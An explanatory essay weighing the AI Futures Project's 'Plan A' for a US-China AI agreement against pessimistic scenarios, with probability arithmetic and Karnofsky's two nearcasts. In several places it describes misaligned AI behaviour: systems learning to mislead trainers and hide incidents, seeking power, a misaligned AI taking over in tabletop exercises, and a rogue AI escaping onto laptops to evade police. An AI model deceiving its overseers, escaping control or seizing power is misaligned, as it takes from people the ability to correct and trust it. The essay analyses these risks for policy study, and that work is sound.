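In the early 2030s, existing companies train more capable models in monitored data centres. The two governments jointly raise the limit on capability, and people everywhere can use the results. Regulators push companies to improve their models mainly by using more compute, because a secret project can copy a better algorithm but not a data centre.

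Alexander gives three reasons not to go more slowly. First, arms control agreements tend to break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, secret projects get closer to success each year. Eventually, better chips and algorithms could let someone train a dangerous system on a university's equipment, and inspectors could not find every such machine. Third, a long delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics. These are reasons to finish within a decade or two.

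Even the slow version would be faster than any period in history. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading permits for it. World output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. The limit is partly meant to prevent another arms race. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would gain a ninefold advantage over China's within ten years.

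Kokotajlo's team acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to stay near 3% a year. A reader with industrial experience also doubted that robots could build factories so quickly, since even folding sheet metal is a hard problem for machine learning. The team answers that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to having capable robots. Slower growth wouldn't make the agreement less safe, but it would make it harder to win support for, because much of Plan A's appeal is that everyone gets rich.

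In the scenario, the share of American adults with paid work falls from 62% in 2027 to 8% by 2036–37.

A citizen's dividend replaces wages. It starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Plan A ties the dividend to the production of compute and adjusts the amounts for a steep fall in prices. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubled each year would only quadruple. The rest of the growth must come from the link to compute, the adjustment for prices, or a larger share of output going to the dividend, so the $1.6 million isn't comparable to an ordinary salary. It would buy a lot of what robots can make, such as new apartments, but it couldn't buy everyone a house on the same beach.

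Kokotajlo is confident that people would be comfortable but much less sure what society would be like. AI systems might think 100 times as fast as people, but people would still need time to change their minds. He expects today's political factions to disappear and new ideologies to replace some of the old ones.

In 2037, AI also produces reliable lie detectors. The team considers them about two-thirds likely at this level of AI and says that Plan A doesn't depend on them. But when asked why a secret project wouldn't have caught up by 2040, a team member said lie detectors were one reason to be confident that none existed. The team member added that inspectors would very likely find such a project without lie detectors, but that this was less certain. Lie detectors therefore matter somewhat more to the plan than the team suggests.

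### The pause and the handover

In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop raising the limit. AI can now outperform top human experts, but it is not yet superintelligent. Researchers run these systems only in secure, closely monitored facilities until they have good reason to trust them.

The plan for solving alignment follows the bootstrapping argument but allows several extra years. A billion AI researchers working at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in one year, and Kokotajlo thinks they could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. He doubts that people alone could do it in ten. Ideally, researchers would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI whose safety they could prove.

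One reader found it hard to believe that people could live alongside millions of human-level AIs for years and still be free to decide whether to hand over power. A team member replied that if containment won't work at that level, governments should pause at a lower level of capability. This is sensible, but governments would have to recognise the dangerous level before reaching it.

If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. This seems to conflict with Alexander's reasons for finishing within a decade or two. The two positions are consistent only if inspectors improve faster than cheats do, which the team expects by 2040.

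Around 2040, when researchers are very confident that AI systems are aligned, governments hand the systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Human leaders still decide everyday policy, but AI systems control the nuclear weapons and can refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Countries may give their AI systems different values or let companies and individuals choose the values, and the systems then bargain over any conflicts.

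This is the least reversible step in the story, since people can't easily take power back from a system that is entitled to refuse them. It could prevent a war or a dictatorship, but it makes the accuracy of the alignment research matter more than anything else in the plan. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander says the timing is mainly to keep the story moving. If the AI systems say they need until 2100 to be sure superintelligence is safe, he thinks people should wait.

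### Who gets the galaxies

In the epilogue, governments and superintelligent AI divide up space. Everyone receives tickets worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies if the reachable universe contains 20 billion. People can sell their tickets. Rules against slavery and torture apply everywhere.

The division starts out equal but may not stay equal, because people can sell their tickets. Someone who sells a ticket also gives up their descendants' share, and the buyer's family might keep it for billions of years. One reader warned against accepting a permanent underclass, even a rich one. The risk of such an underclass is a good reason to restrict sales, as Growiec and colleagues would do with shares of capital.

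Another reader worried about almost the opposite: few people would need to sell, so religious and political fanatics would keep large parts of the universe and might ask AI to make sure they never changed their minds. A defender of the epilogue replied that agreements to live and let live have usually worked better than fighting over whose values should win, and suggested that everyone could have a right to leave.

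The same discussion raised the more basic question of why people shouldn't wait a little longer and ask superintelligent AI what a good civilisation would look like before dividing anything. The rules against torture already depend on such AI to work out what counts as torture. A team member agreed that consulting AI was basically the right approach and said that the epilogue was meant as a concrete illustration. The team also wishes it had thought more carefully about how AI would become good at philosophy, and fears that this may be very difficult. Waiting seems better, because dividing the universe among its present owners is a clear case of lock-in.

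### If the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, objects that Plan A adds "dry tinder" because companies build huge amounts of compute that only regulation keeps them from using to improve AI. If the rules collapsed, they could redirect it quickly. The team estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower. If a tenfold increase made it six times faster, a dangerous transition that would have taken a year before the deal would take two months after it.

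The team answers that the buildup is reversible, since destroying the new data centres would return compute to its earlier level. But by then those data centres would support most of the economy and pay for everyone's dividend. Governments would have to give all this up just when they trusted each other least. If one refused, the other could bomb its data centres, but the plan's safety would then depend on both sides treating such an attack as limited.

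Destroying chips also wouldn't erase what laboratories had learned. Only a few companies are near the frontier today, but after ten years of openness, dozens of laboratories around the world might know how to build superintelligence, and a new agreement would have to include all of them.

### Should research be public?

Published research can't be taken back either, so total transparency is hard to reconcile with reversibility. One critic expects researchers to discover a learning method so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. If someone published it, controls on giant data centres would no longer help. The critic favours punishing researchers who spread such discoveries, and points out that the United States has long restricted publication on radar and nuclear weapons.

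The team replies that openness discourages the search for such methods, because a company can't profit from a discovery it has to give away. Restricting what researchers can say would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Others think the team overestimates how much openness discourages research, since a company can still profit from being first. The history of AI partly supports them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and other companies built on it.

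Secrecy also causes problems, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, either could use it without the other noticing. One participant in the discussion guessed that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, which would make a discovery that works on modest hardware less likely. The disagreement is mostly about that number, which nobody knows with much confidence.

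Companies would resist total research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR employee, calls it "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and America would lose much of its lead. The likely substitute is a narrower system in which outside auditors see the research. This would allow less public scrutiny but also spread fewer dangerous methods, so it may be better than the version in the scenario.

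Monitoring also has gaps. Another reader noted that the team admits a cheat could hide research in messages that inspectors monitor. The team gives precise targets for how much of the world's compute inspectors should verify, but no comparable estimate of how much research could be hidden this way.

### Fewer chips, or a full stop

A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on the scenario, prefers restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. The team considers this one of about five plans that can compete with its own. Restricting chips would leave less compute for companies to redirect if the deal failed, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge ideas. But a secret project could copy the better algorithms, and the rest of the world would have fewer chips to stay ahead of it.

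A critic of Plan A wrote a short story to show how hard it is to regulate ideas. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, but standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 employees, some of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre's effect on fish. By the time it contacts India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so no one pursues the matter. While the president is busy with a war and a conference about the fish, later tests suggest that the AI may be becoming more deceptive.

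The critic doubts that such regulators could slow progress by more than half. The team hopes AI advisers would make governments more competent. They might, but the officials in the story already have useful evidence and keep finding reasons not to act on it. Clear limits on physical chips would make it harder for them to justify inaction.

*Plan S* would shut down advanced AI development for decades. The team says it might be better than Plan A, and that its main drawback is that the agreement would probably break down eventually. The same critic would therefore have governments destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and specialised machines that make them. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give diplomats time to negotiate a new agreement.

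A team member answered that a secret project with 100,000 chips would hardly matter in Plan A but might matter a lot in a world without modern computers. By 2040 the project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times better and be a few years from automating AI research. The critic thought this unlikely, arguing that chips tend to fail after about five years, spies would probably discover the project, and its AI would have no robot industry to take over.

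The other disagreement is about what people would do with the extra time. The critic hopes that a century of ordinary progress would make great powers as friendly as France and Germany are today. Another supporter of a long pause wants to use it to make people more intelligent, so they can better solve alignment. Kokotajlo's side argues that doing this for most of the population would take at least 40 years, and that smarter people might just race faster. Plan A also includes a cure for cancer by 2035, which people who are ill now have good reason to want.

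Plan S looks better the more one fears that alignment will take many decades and trusts governments to keep an agreement for that long. Someone who thinks both that alignment is very hard and that agreements soon collapse has no attractive option, but might still prefer to destroy the chip factories, because this is the only proposal here that would leave the world with much less compute after an agreement collapsed.

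### Politics in Washington and Beijing

Politics is the least developed part of the scenario. It omits a government takeover of AI companies, and that omission looks more serious given the argument of one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement. The reader points out that the government already has wide powers under the Defense Production Act, and that Americans once voted for politicians who banned alcohol. If presidential candidates are competing to sound tough on unpopular companies, one of them may well promise to seize them. The reader also doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. A takeover would make broad diffusion much harder, since the government would then control the most capable systems.

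The team would pitch the plan to the current administration or any later one. It expects more political support as the effects of AI become obvious, though by then it might be too late.

The plan could also be a serious mistake. Alexander says that if AI produces only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters. Readers of Astral Codex Ten replied that it would matter, because the plan would delay useful inventions for no reason. One of them guessed that the team would rather make this mistake than be unprepared for superintelligence. That preference is reasonable, but it gives politicians a reason to wait for stronger evidence, which the team thinks is too risky.

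The scenario also needs to explain China's motives in more detail. An agreement that made ordinary Chinese citizens much richer might weaken the small group of leaders who have to sign it. A defender of the scenario replied that these leaders would be in greater danger if America won the race, which seems right as long as they believe America is winning.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that shared fear would not be enough to produce an agreement between America and China. The two countries would still have to decide who keeps the lead, who sets the limits on AI, who inspects military sites and how to divide the gains. Friedman says Plan A avoids this problem by giving China much of what it would want. China's consent is therefore plausible largely because the writers stipulate generous American concessions. A real president would have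 to persuade Congress to publish America's most valuable research and move its newest data centres within range of Chinese missiles.

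## How plausible and how useful they are beside pessimistic scenarios

Friedman's objection concerns how likely Plan A is, which is a separate question from whether having such a plan is useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the war would matter enormously. For the same reason, a best-case scenario can be worth writing even if it will probably never happen. A likely scenario can be useless if nobody can affect whether it happens.

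### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an optimistic scenario needs five things to go right. The United States and China agree to slow down, inspectors can catch cheating, the agreement lasts ten years, researchers solve alignment in that time, and governments share the gains widely. If each has a 70% chance and the five are independent, the chance of all five is

0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about 17%.

Independence means that success at one step doesn't change the odds of the next, which is hard to believe here. Two governments that have agreed to slow down will probably pay for good inspections, and an agreement that inspectors can check should last longer. Suppose each success makes the next more likely, so that the first step has a 70% chance and the other four have chances of 80%, 85%, 90% and 90% if every earlier step has succeeded. The whole scenario then has a 39% chance.

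The second calculation is usually more realistic, but it is also easier to abuse. An author can always justify a higher number for step four by assuming that people became more sensible after step three. Authors also leave conditions out. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that Plan A needs political leaders to treat AI and China as a single issue, though most now see them as unrelated. Adding a sixth independent condition at 70% would lower the original estimate from 17% to 12%.

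Both calculations assume a single route to a good outcome, but there may be several. If three independent routes each have a 17% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.832³, or 42%. But most routes share some conditions. For example, a treaty, a national law and a cautious leading company all give researchers more time, and all three fail if alignment can't be solved in that time. The table shows what happens when the three routes share some of their five conditions, with every condition still at 70% and otherwise independent.

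| Conditions shared by all three routes | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One | 39% |
| Two | 35% |
| Three | 30% |
| Four | 23% |
| All five | 17% |

Sharing one condition takes away little of the benefit of having several plans, but three plans that differ in only one step are hardly better than one, even if they have different names and supporters.

A pessimistic scenario should pass the same test. Suppose that companies automate AI research, the resulting systems are misaligned, safety tests miss this, developers give the systems wide powers anyway, and the systems manage to take control. If these five steps are independent and each has a 70% chance, the scenario again has a 17% chance. A pessimist can fairly reply that the early steps make the later ones more likely, or that there are several routes to disaster. But neither side should multiply the steps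 in the other's scenario while adding up the routes in its own. A low probability for one scenario also doesn't establish the other. If a particular good scenario has a 17% chance, the remaining 83% includes good outcomes that nobody has written down.

Pessimistic writers also make later steps look too easy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two stories in which people gradually lose control of society. One is the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and co-authors. In the other, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička finds that the feedback in both stories only makes matters worse. The people in them hardly organise against what is happening, although in the past people have often resisted new technologies or changed their course.

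If resistance grows along with the harm, each step becomes less likely than the one before. Five steps with chances of 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 50% have a 7.5% chance of all happening. This criticism is much weaker against scenarios of sudden takeover, which leave people little time to react. Resistance can also fail or cause harm itself. Jedlička expects that fear of approaching superintelligence could cause severe social conflict, so accounting for resistance doesn't necessarily make a scenario more optimistic.

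### Why detailed stories feel likelier than they are

Readers rarely multiply probabilities as they read a story. Each added event makes the story less likely, or at best leaves its probability unchanged, but a well-chosen event can make it more convincing.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who was outspoken and very bright and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

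Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension in the same year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, so they rated the two events together more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

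Tversky and Kahneman also proposed a simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a series of events leading to it. Someone who has never thought of a way for America and China to agree on AI may consider an agreement almost impossible, then find it more likely after reading Plan A, which describes one in detail. Part of that change is justified, because the reader has learned of a possible route. But a longer or more vivid description doesn't make the route itself more likely.

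This bias affects stories with both happy and terrible endings. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a study of how security officials use fictional scenarios, discusses a further bias that mostly favours the terrible ones. Fear makes people treat possible events as probable, and most people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. So a frightening story about AI may gain more unearned credibility than a cheerful one with the same number of steps.

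The AI policy analyst Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, argues that detail creates a "false sense of coherence" and that Plan A mixes claims about what is true, what will happen and what ought to happen in one narrative. Kokotajlo partly accepts the second criticism and regrets not marking more clearly which parts are recommendations. For example, the team recommends a citizen's dividend that includes some foreign aid. The plan gives foreigners smaller payments because the team predicts that is what Americans would accept, but the team would prefer equal payments in the long run.

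The detail is also useful, since critics found many of Plan A's weak points only because the team had specified so much. Readers can sensibly estimate the probability of the ending before reading the story, and then explain any change in their estimate. Asking for a number of cases instead of a percentage also seems to help. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A reader of a scenario could similarly ask how many of 100 worlds that start like ours would reach its ending.

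### Karnofsky's two stories

A good way to avoid being misled by a persuasive story is to read another that starts in the same place and ends differently. Karnofsky's two nearcasts from 2023, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* and *Success without dignity*, both start in a world unprepared for transformative AI, but they differ on what happens when ordinary companies take ordinary precautions.

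| | Catastrophe story | Success story |
|---|---|---|
| Training | People reward results that look good, so systems learn to mislead them | Feedback is accurate enough to teach systems what people want |
| Aims | Systems come to seek power over the long term | Systems of about human ability may have no ambitious aims of their own |
| Testing | Reported incidents fall because systems get better at hiding | Deliberate attacks and AI "watchdogs" expose real faults |
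| Reading a model's internal workings | Researchers see signs of power-seeking, but others dispute what they mean | Researchers may learn enough to correct systems of about human ability |
| Balance of power | Misaligned systems run companies and control weapons | Aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones |

Karnofsky considers three objections to his success story. AI might become much more powerful than its supervisors before they have aligned human-level systems to help them. Human-level AI might inevitably have ambitious, misaligned aims. Or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered. He thinks each of these is less than 50% likely.

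The success story may need all three objections to be wrong. If each has a 45% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.55³, or 17%, so someone can find each argument for disaster unconvincing and still think disaster likely. At 50% each, the chance would be 12.5%, close to the "more than 10%" that Karnofsky gives for avoiding a takeover. These chances are higher if the objections tend to be right or wrong together.

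Evidence since 2023 supports different parts of each story. AI training now looks more like the catastrophe story, since companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, including on long tasks that reward only the result. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents also show that capable systems can cause real harm while pursuing a goal someone gave them.

Yet the incidents don't fit the catastrophe story neatly. In that story, the number of known incidents falls until managers can present a chart of the decline as proof that their systems are safe. In 2026, companies have instead disclosed incidents more serious than any before. Their models behaved badly but didn't hide it very well, which is slightly encouraging about people's ability to notice. If the number of incidents now falls, that could mean models are behaving better, as in the optimistic story, or hiding more,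 as in the catastrophe story, and the numbers alone won't settle which is right. Better scores for newer Claude models on behavioural audits are ambiguous for the same reason. Evidence from inside the models, or from situations in which they had no reason to suspect a test, would be more informative.

Institutions have done somewhat better than they do in either story. In the catastrophe story, a manager rejects every proposal to slow down because a less cautious competitor would go ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down, though only by weeks. In the success story, the research field hardly grows, whereas AI systems now do some alignment research themselves. Some of the precautions Karnofsky imagined are also in use, including AI systems that check other AI systems. These precautions have worked less well than he hoped, as the incidents at Anthropic showed.

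### What people say the odds are

In late July 2026, Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he and his co-writers put the probability of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. He also sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Rodriguez and Cox compare that risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and one bullet in six chambers gives a similar 17% chance of death. Combining the 5% to 20% and 15% estimates, the chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe is between 4% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.20 × 0.85).

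Kokotajlo considers several parts of the plan unlikely, including a major deal with China and any rule that slows companies substantially. Total research transparency is probably the least likely. If governments did adopt the plan, he thinks it would most likely fail because regulators approved a dangerous AI system that they believed was safe. He expects this danger to be greatest in the first years, before regulators gain experience. The next most likely failure is that the agreement breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that is unrelated to AI.

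These probabilities are personal judgements. The team has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, which come a little closer to the test of imagining 100 worlds. Most started a few months before AI could automate AI research, with no agreement in place. They usually ended with superintelligence within about a year and with people handing more and more control to AI systems to beat one another. In one game, the AI systems at several companies warned that they couldn't safely align their successors, and the chief executives told them to go faster.

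About ten exercises began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. 80,000 Hours quotes Kokotajlo as saying that these went much better on average, though not always well. In roughly two of them, governments restricted compute without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment research hardly advanced. A new administration then removed the limits, and a misaligned AI took over. In another exercise, researchers did solve alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

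These results are a poor basis for probabilities, because ten games are very few and the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned. The number of takeovers therefore partly reflects what the players already believed. The failures still show what happened when players kept the limits on compute but dropped another part of the plan, which makes it harder to argue that a simplified Plan A would be nearly as good.

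Three or four of the exercises reached an ending that was neither optimistic nor pessimistic. An international group had shut down most AI development and was slowly rebuilding it, while America or China ran a small secret project. A rogue AI, whose escape had led governments to agree to cooperate, was moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. It was the smartest mind in the world but had very little compute. These games ran out of time before it was clear who would win.

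*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, also reports great uncertainty among a much larger group, 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

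Those answers predate the agents and incidents of 2026, and skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. The survey's timing estimates were also unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047, and that the framing of a question can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years. Still, the survey suggests that many researchers took both a very good and a very bad future seriously, which is a reason to write scenarios of both kinds.

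### How *AI 2027* has held up

Some of the dates in *AI 2027* have passed, so its writers can begin to check their method. In July 2026, Kokotajlo thought events were roughly following the story. He believes the length of the coding tasks AI can complete has grown faster than exponentially, as the scenario predicted, though METR ran out of hard enough tasks before anyone could be sure. *Introducing Plan A* also credits the scenario with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026.

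He says he made two notable mistakes, in opposite directions. Nothing AI does in the story's version of 2026 is as bad as the attack on Hugging Face. He also expected the leading AI company to win over the American government, whereas the Trump administration has repeatedly fought with Anthropic. A year or two earlier, he would have said that alignment was going better than he had expected and governance worse, but now he would say almost the opposite.

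The story also moves faster than its lead writer currently expects. OpenBrain's AI is doing most of the company's research by autumn 2027, while Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. A delay of about a year is small compared with the disagreements among experts, but it would matter a lot to a government deciding when to start negotiating.

This is a respectable record, but Kokotajlo is grading his own work. Krier complains that people in this community are selective when they assess their political predictions. Kokotajlo's admission that he misjudged the administration is a partial answer. A stricter assessment would list every prediction, count the misses, and compare the result with predictions made by extending existing trends. It would also give less credit for predicting that AI would improve, which many people expected, than for predicting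 how it would improve.

Even a perfect score for *AI 2027* would be little evidence about Plan A's later years, because *AI 2027* predicts what people will do, while Plan A assumes that one government acts unusually well. Only the years before the agreement can be checked in a similar way. In Plan A, AI still hasn't automated coding in 2028, and AI is the main issue in that year's presidential election. Kokotajlo thinks the real world will probably move somewhat faster, which would leave less time to prepare an agreement.

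### When an unlikely plan is worth pursuing

A plan can be unlikely to succeed and still be the best thing to work on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if nothing changes and 15% under the plan. The 50% is an illustration, though Kokotajlo does think that AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If someone's work raises the chance that governments adopt the plan by one percentage point, the total risk falls by

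0.01 × (50% − 15%) = 0.35 percentage points.

That is true whether the chance of adoption rises from 5% to 6% or from 50% to 51%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by 0.35 percentage points would save 28 million lives on average. A government would usually spend a lot of money for a much smaller benefit.

The result depends mostly on the risk without the plan. If that risk is 30%, the same work lowers the total risk by 0.15 points. At 15% it makes no difference, and at 5% it adds 0.1 points, because the plan is then more dangerous than what it replaces. People who think alignment will be easy therefore have a good reason to oppose Plan A, besides the benefits they expect to lose through delay. The gain is also smaller if the extra point comes from another plan that would have worked nearly as well. If advocates of Plan A only win over people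 who would otherwise have secured a ban with a 20% risk, they lower the total by 0.05 points.

The possible harms of an optimistic scenario can matter as much as its chance of success. Suppose that Plan A's chance rises from 10% to 11%, but the optimistic talk makes companies slightly less careful in the 89% of cases where nobody adopts the plan. If the risk in those cases rises from 50% to 50.4%, this adds about 0.36 percentage points to the overall risk (0.89 × 0.4) and cancels the whole benefit.

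It is also hard to know whether anyone's writing can raise the chance of adoption by a whole percentage point. Kokotajlo's own estimate rose after the attack on Hugging Face, and events like that may affect politics far more than any scenario does. *Introducing Plan A* offers a reasonable reply from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that real political change happens in a crisis and that what people do then depends on which plausible plans are ready. On this view, the scenario affects what a government does once a crisis has frightened it into acting.

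### What each kind is good for

Pessimistic scenarios are better at finding weaknesses. In 2001, an American exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack. Montgomery and Nelson explain that it exposed how little spare capacity hospitals had, how few options officials could think of, and how state and federal governments would come into conflict. These lessons hold even if a smallpox attack is unlikely, and most would apply to a natural epidemic. Similarly, *AI 2027* shows how a system could deceive the people at AI companies who rely on it to do their research.

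Optimistic scenarios are more useful than a list of weaknesses for deciding what to build, because the writer has to work out how the characters get safely from one year to the next. Working out these steps led the AI Futures Project to add a crash programme for verification to Plan A. Kokotajlo says that the two governments could start a verified agreement immediately, without any new technology, by sending people to data centres to confirm that the chips are cold and switched off. But the chips would bring in no revenue for the 6 to 18 months it would take to install monitoring equipment. If companies developed the equipment first, existing data centres could keep serving customers while inspectors made sure that nobody used them for large training runs.

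Some of this preparation would be useful even if Plan A never happened. The team's list for the next few years includes whistleblower protections, better chip tracking, and government agencies that can test AI models themselves. A government that later chose a complete ban would need most of the same things, and so would one that only wanted to know what companies were doing. Sarma and colleagues observe that planning for a difficult scenario often produces tools that also help in easier ones.

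An optimistic scenario can also follow a particular policy through to its results, which forecasts usually don't do. An official who is told that some disaster has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any given policy would change that figure. The scenario at least offers an answer that others can dispute. Scott Alexander hopes people will use Plan A as a minimum standard, so that a politician who proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme has to explain where it leads and whether the result would be as good.

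The standard works only if people know what the plan contains. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* recommends studying the plan but doesn't endorse it. It predicts that most people who discuss the plan won't read it and will reduce it to a few sentences. Kokotajlo has already met this problem, and he is most frustrated by the mistaken belief that Plan A would create a global regulator.

### How optimism can do harm

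The most obvious danger of best-case scenarios is complacency. Montgomery and Nelson warn that exploring a scenario can make its outcome seem more likely, and people who expect a good ending may do less to bring it about. Sarma and colleagues advise planners not to base their preparations on comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

Karnofsky wrote that *Success without dignity* was "not meant to make anyone relax". He thinks people accomplish most when the outcome is still in doubt. A small improvement in alignment or security would hardly matter if either disaster or success were nearly certain. When neither is, many modest efforts can each change the odds. He compares society's likely response to AI to a mosquito net full of holes, which may still keep someone from getting malaria.

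Karnofsky's belief that the outcome is still in doubt also affects which work seems worth doing. People who think only a miracle can save the world tend to concentrate on gaining time and finding brilliant researchers. Karnofsky suspects that this view appeals to some of them because it lets them avoid public relations, negotiating with officials and other work they dislike. If luck might be enough for a good outcome, that work matters too. But this argument is of little use with a chief executive who already believes everything will be fine.

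Companies can also use optimistic stories as a pretext for racing to build AI. A company that hopes AI systems will solve alignment can cite that hope as a reason to build those systems sooner. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found a stronger version of this argument in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, which presents technology as the solution to every material problem and treats regulators as obstacles. On this view, growth alone will bring a wonderful future, so caution only delays it.

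Plan A's defenders can answer that the plan comes with conditions, and that nobody can honestly use it to justify racing while rejecting them. A company that cites the plan's cure for cancer should also accept its limits on capability and publish its research. This is a good test of sincerity, but it works only if the public remembers the conditions as well as the cure. Pessimistic stories can also encourage racing. Someone who finishes *AI 2027* convinced that a hostile superintelligence is coming may decide that their own country should build superintelligence first.

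A subtle danger of writing scenarios is becoming attached to one path, which the AI Futures Project itself lists among the drawbacks. Planners often anchor on one scenario and keep adjusting it when they should be looking for a different one. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that competing stories about AI share this fault. They compared Andreessen's manifesto with a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, and with the philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present injustices. They concluded that all three kinds of narrative tend to present AI's course as fixed and so narrow the range of policies that people consider.

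Their evidence is thin, since they examined only one text from each group, and a group that calls for an international halt to AI development plainly thinks people can change AI's course. The warning still applies to Plan A, which has attracted so much attention partly because it has few detailed competitors. One critic of the AI Futures Project objected that the plan relies on countries threatening and bargaining with each other when they disagree about safety, and that bargaining power is a poor guide to wise decisions. A member of the project replied that the team would gladly adopt a better system if anyone proposed one. The reply is open-minded, but it means critics must design an alternative before they can change the plan.

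Authors can reduce the danger by saying in advance what would make them give up their preferred path. Kokotajlo says that he might support a long shutdown instead if he became convinced that international agreements could last for decades, and that he would want something faster than Plan A if he decided that no deal with China could be verified. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose similar triggers for reviewing their assumptions, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

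Preparing only for the worst can do harm too. Montgomery and Nelson cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for one encouraged the military to keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely. An AI policy based entirely on fear of losing to China could do similar harm if it led each country to put barely tested systems in charge of its defences.
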